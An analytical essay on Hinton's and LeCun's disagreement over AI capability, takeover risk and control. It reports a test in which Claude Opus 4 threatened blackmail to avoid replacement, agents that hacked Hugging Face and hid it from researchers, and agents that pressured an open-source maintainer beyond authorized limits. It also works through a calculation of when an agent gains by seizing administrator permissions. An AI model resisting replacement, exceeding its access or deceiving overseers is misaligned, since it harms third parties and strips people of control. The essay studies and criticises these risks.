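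The number of guards matters as well as their resolve. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of winning over any one guard and can try 100 of them. If one guard can cancel the shutdown, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If canceling takes two guards and the AI has to win over each separately, its chance with any pair is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000, so trying 100 pairs gives it only about a 1 percent chance. This last figure rests on the optimistic assumption that an argument that works on one guard is no likelier to work on the other. Even so, Hinton's reply to "just turn them off" is much stronger when the shutdown depends on a single tired engineer than when it follows a well-designed procedure.

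People's attachment to an AI system may be a bigger problem than its ability to persuade them with arguments. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The protest delayed the model's retirement until the following February, even though, as far as anyone knows, the model had not tried to prevent it.

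Hinton's favorite example is blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic's testers gave emails from an invented company to its model Claude Opus 4. The emails showed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Hinton stressed to Thompson that nobody had trained it to do this. The engineer was fictional, so the test is evidence that a model may try coercion but doesn't show whether a real engineer would give in.

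An AI system that hides its actions could avoid having to persuade people not to shut it off, since nobody would try before noticing that something was wrong. Hinton said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had also conspired to hide their actions from researchers (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). That is at least as worrying as anything in the persuasion experiments, and it happened outside a laboratory scenario.

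### Hinton's dates and odds

In May 2023 Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*. His prediction about reasoning, made that October, covers the period to 2028 and looks far less bold after the 2026 advances in mathematics and software. Later that month he told an audience in Toronto that his best guess was that AI would take over, adding "I hope I'm wrong", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023).

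By July 2025 Hinton had accepted Thompson's summary of his view, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years, and made clear that he meant AI wiping out everyone. He said such numbers were "just gut feelings". In September 2026 the BBC asked him about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hinton said that 10 percent "seems not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one. The News International reported Hinton's figure as "over" 10 percent, which was the researcher's wording.

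Hinton's estimate fell from 20 to 10 percent, but the period it covered also halved, so the drop does not mean he had become less worried. At a constant annual risk, 20 percent over 20 years is equivalent to 1 − √0.8, or about 10.6 percent, over ten. He did change his mind about timing. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he told the BBC that he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

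These odds are hard to reconcile with his best guess in 2023 that a takeover would happen, which presumably meant he thought it more likely than not. The gap may exist partly because people could survive a takeover. He may also be moving the estimate he gives publicly toward the views of other experts, as he thought LeCun should.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his 10 to 20 percent estimate was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing out a serious risk rather than making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports both statements. Huang's "all" is an exaggeration, but Hinton admits that one prediction was badly wrong. He said in 2016 that AI would be much better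 than doctors at reading medical scans by 2021, and he has since conceded that he was too early by a factor of about three.

The bus comparison assumes what Huang disputes. Crash records can show how dangerous a bus is, but Hinton agrees that no comparable records exist for AI. He also told the BBC that it would be foolish to put the risk at only 1 percent, a surprisingly firm claim about a number that nobody knows how to estimate. His case for caution does not need that precision, since even a 1 percent chance of human extinction would be intolerable.

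His latest warning is easier to check. In November 2026, he said AI could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems (Booth, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*). People will know by the end of 2027 whether such an incident happened, though he said only that it could.

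## How far the disagreement about risk depends on capability

### How each man explains the split

In May 2024, Hinton told Thompson that his and LeCun's views of AI's power were "one difference" between them, then called this "a main difference", according to dig.watch's automatic transcript. He did not name any other differences.

LeCun also traces the split to a judgement of what AI can do. According to a translated report of his May 2026 interview on the Unsupervised Learning podcast, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he said that Hinton changed his mind when GPT-4 appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Hinton dates his change of mind to the beginning of that year and credits his work on low-power computers. Either way, Hinton changed his estimate of how soon machines would overtake people.

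LeCun and Hinton's disagreement about risk does not depend only on how capable they expect AI to become. LeCun has publicly assumed that AI will surpass people, and he was no more worried about the risk.

### LeCun's case that smarter machines will obey

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He also said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported both remarks.

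A takeover requires an AI able to carry one out and a failure to control it:

P(takeover) = P(able enough) × P(control fails, given that it is able enough)

LeCun thinks machines will almost certainly match or exceed human intelligence eventually, so the limits of language models can only delay the danger. Anyone who shares that forecast and puts the eventual risk below 1 in 10,000 must also put the chance of losing control of such machines below about 1 in 10,000.

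LeCun gave his fullest argument for such confidence in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He began by claiming that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. He argued that evolution gave that wish to social animals such as baboons, wolves and people, while orangutans, which are almost as smart as people, lack it because they live alone. When he made the same case to TIME, the interviewer objected that the people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that the urge has nothing to do with intelligence. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because if thousands of groups build powerful AI, the most aggressive system matters more than the typical one.

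Orangutans are also an unfortunate example, because people have cleared much of their forest for timber and palm oil, and hardly anyone did so to dominate orangutans. LeCun told Fridman it was preposterous to worry that AI might eliminate people simply because it doesn't care about them, since AI systems will not be a species competing with ours. But palm oil companies aren't a species either, and they still harm orangutans by clearing their forest.

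LeCun's argument is stronger when he says that people will set the goals. He told TIME that building a drive to dominate into an AI would be stupid and that nobody would buy the product. He is probably right about most developers, but the interviewer asked about a person who wants to dominate and deliberately programs that goal into an AI. He answered that smarter, good AI systems would take down the bad one.

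LeCun told Fridman that this "smart AI police" would also deal with manipulation. A hostile system would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would treat its messages as spam. This is a reasonable reply to Hinton's fear of persuasion as long as the assistants are loyal and about as capable as the attacker. It doesn't help if control fails because of a flaw that all the systems share, since the assistants would have it too. TIME's interviewer pointed out that real police have a monopoly on force, which open release would take away. LeCun answered that anyone in the United States can buy a gun. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI, which does little to support his analogy.

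LeCun expects engineers to start with something about as smart as a cat or a parrot, add guardrails, see what goes wrong and fix it. Engineers made turbojets reliable this way over decades, without a general theory of turbojet safety. LeCun does not claim that anyone can prove an AI system safe, but he called it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone.

Trial and error works when engineers can see a fault and survive it. A crack in a turbine blade is present on the test stand as well as in flight, but an AI that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Trial and error also takes time. METR estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, the length will grow about tenfold in a year, and engineers will not get the decades they had with turbojets. LeCun told Fridman that human-level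 AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. His confidence that engineers can correct their mistakes as they go therefore depends partly on his forecast of capability.

### Control as a subgoal

Hinton's reply does not require a machine that wants to dominate anyone. He told Thompson that an AI agent asked to get a traveler from Europe to North America will adopt the subgoal of getting the traveler to the airport. Once agents can set their own subgoals, he argued, getting more control is a subgoal that is useful for almost everything.

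Suppose a company asks an agent to finish a large data-processing job by Friday. If nobody interferes, the agent has a 95 percent chance of finishing on time. There is a 10 percent chance that an administrator will stop it to free up the computers, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. The agent could first give itself the administrator's permissions, after which nobody could stop it. Doing this takes some time and lowers its chance from 95 to 93 percent. An agent whose only goal is to finish on time will take the permissions, because 93 is more than 85.5.

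In general, let *s* be the chance of finishing undisturbed, *q* the chance of an interruption and *c* the amount by which the detour lowers *s*. Taking control pays whenever

*q* × *s* > *c*

In the example, 0.095 is greater than 0.02. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that books flights or runs a laboratory, because the inequality is not specific to data processing.

The amount of control worth having is usually small, though. An agent that books flights might gain from a saved password but would gain almost nothing from running the airline, and trying to seize it would ruin the agent's chance of booking the flight. Taking over the world makes sense as a subgoal only for a system that could do it easily, which would have to be far more capable than the people in its way. Hinton's control argument therefore depends on his capability argument. More capable systems have a lower *c*,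 so more kinds of control become worth taking.

LeCun's answer would be to add a penalty that makes taking control unattractive again. In the example, a penalty worth more than 7.5 percentage points would keep the agent from taking the permissions. The designers would have to define "taking control" broadly enough to cover the agent copying itself to another machine, persuading the administrator to go home early, and anything else a smarter system might think of.

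Hinton does not expect very smart systems to misunderstand their instructions. In an interview with *The Atlantic* that Ma summarizes, he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. On this account, better understanding makes one kind of disaster less likely. Hinton still worries that a system could know exactly what people want and take control away from them because that would be the quickest way to achieve it.

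### Guardrails and maternal instincts

LeCun's remedy is a design he calls objective-driven AI. It uses a world model to predict the result, *f*(*s*, *a*), of each possible action, and chooses the action with the lowest total cost:

total cost = *T*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) + *G*₁(*f*(*s*, *a*)) + *G*₂(*f*(*s*, *a*)) + …

Here *T* measures how far the predicted state is from completing the task, and each *G* is a guardrail that adds a penalty if the predicted state breaks a rule. LeCun suggested to Fridman that one guardrail could require the system to obey humans and another could forbid it to obey them if that would hurt other humans. These rules closely resemble Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and many of Asimov's robot stories are about how such laws go wrong.

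The design has an advantage over language models, which users can persuade to misbehave despite their training. In LeCun's system, the penalties apply to every action before the system takes it, whatever the user types. But a computer cannot directly measure whether someone has been hurt or disobeyed. Engineers would have to train a measure from examples, and it would be wrong in some situations the examples did not cover. A system that searches thousands of plans for the one with the lowest penalty will tend to find plans whose harm the measure misses. LeCun expects to correct such errors as they turn up, but nobody has yet built a human-level system of this kind on which to test that approach.

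LeCun's argument that AI will be controllable does not cover language models. He told Fridman that people who call LLMs uncontrollable are right, and by May 2026 he was calling them "intrinsically unsafe", according to Unsupervised Learning's description of the episode. This does not worry him because he thinks LLMs will never be capable enough for it to matter and that something controllable will replace them. If he is wrong and language models, or systems built around them, reach human level first, his control argument gives no reason to expect them to obey, and he would have to agree with Hinton or find another argument.

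Hinton proposed his own remedy at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said developers should give AI "maternal instincts", because a mother and her baby were the only good example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He had already told Thompson that the way to make a model empathetic is to train it on data that shows empathy, not to adjust its connections by hand. This remedy is more a hope than a design, because a model trained on kind behavior learns to produce it, but developers can't easily tell whether the model would remain kind once it no longer needed their approval.

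LeCun responded that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what he himself had advocated for years. He named empathy and submission to humans as guardrails and compared built-in objectives to the instincts of animals. The two remedies overlap, since both men want to build concern for people into the machine instead of relying on external controls, but they differ over who ends up in charge. LeCun told Fridman that everyone would be the boss of a staff of very smart virtual people. In Hinton's comparison the AI is the mother, and a mother responds to her baby's crying but decides for herself what is good for it. A baby also eventually grows up, while people might never catch up with the AI. Hinton's remedy could therefore succeed completely and still leave people without control over their future, which is a catastrophe under the usual definition of existential risk.

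### Marcus, Ng and the Munk debate

Gary Marcus, who also took part in the 2023 quarrel, combines these views differently. He denies that language models understand, yet he thought LeCun had no plausible case on risk. Marcus considers extinction unlikely, but he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The models' poor understanding is one of his reasons to worry, and he has argued that unreliable AI is dangerous if people give it enough power.

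Andrew Ng discussed the question with Hinton in June 2023 and wrote afterward that they both thought AI models understand the world. In his newsletter that August, he supported this view with a study of a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that the model's internal activity tracked which pieces were on which squares, although it had been given no description of the board. Ng nevertheless rejects fears of extinction, and he once compared worrying about evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

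| | Takes the danger of losing control seriously | Rejects fears of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Says LLMs understand** | Hinton | Ng |
| **Says LLMs do not understand** | Marcus, with doubts about extinction | LeCun |

Every box in the table has someone in it, so neither belief can be said to follow from the other without further assumptions. But the table cannot show that the two beliefs are unrelated, because four men who became known for disagreeing are not a representative sample of the field. Someone who comes to think AI is more capable may also reasonably become more worried.

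Hinton's estimates of the risk also vary more than his view of what AI can do. In September 2026, he called an estimate of 1 percent foolish. A month later, the headline of an interview in the newspaper El País, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), quoted him as saying that he was "not a doomer" and that there was a 1 percent chance of AI destroying us. He may have had different periods or outcomes in mind, but he had not lowered his opinion of language models' abilities.

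Public debate has often mixed the questions of capability and risk. In June 2023, LeCun took part in a Munk debate in Toronto on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion, and Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. The motion did not mention language models or set a date, but all four kept returning to how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it. Proving that LLMs are a dead end would not have defeated the motion, because AI research also includes whatever comes after them, such as the world models that LeCun builds. LeCun's one objection that addressed the motion directly was that engineers would solve the problem of control.

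### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that the agents were instructed to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they then cooperated with each other and deceived the researchers about what they had done. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes and told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable". Higgins (2026) came to much the same conclusion in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writing that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server.

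Good evidence supports this reading. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorized behavior, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). Anthropic found a similar failure behind four incidents involving Claude, all in security tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on the open internet.

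"Totally preventable" is still too strong. In late September OpenAI disclosed more hacks by its agents, and Ma notes that some of them happened after the company had added safeguards in response to the July attack. OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent these hacks and failed. LeCun might say this only shows that the company is bad at security, but then safe AI depends on companies being better at security than they have been so far.

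LeCun's claim that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" is a good answer to anyone who believes they rebelled, but it is also closer to Hinton's position than LeCun seems to think. Hinton complains that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers to complete its task fits that complaint well. If Hinton is right that the agents were deceptive, "exactly" is wrong, since nobody had asked them to hide what they did.

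*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had authorized. Agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, reports 19 instances of unauthorized action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The models were running without their usual safety filters, so the results are weak evidence of how often the public versions would do this.

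A better sandbox would have protected the maintainer, which fits LeCun's reading, but it would not necessarily have fixed the agents' behavior. If the agents believed the maintainer was part of a simulation, the test was mainly at fault. If they would have put the same pressure on someone they knew to be real, a better sandbox would only have contained the problem, and the agents would also have needed better guardrails.

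These incidents are not evidence of a drive to take over. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told AIhub (2026) that the Hugging Face agents were rogue "in some sense", and compared them to an ordinary program that damages a file system before anyone can stop it. Such a program has no ambitions, and the agents in these incidents broke in, lied and hid to complete narrow tasks. Their behavior supports Hinton's claim that harmful subgoals can come from ordinary instructions, but it doesn't show that those subgoals grow into a general pursuit of power. Better evidence of that would be agents that repeatedly collect more access than their task requires, or that try to keep it after the task is finished.
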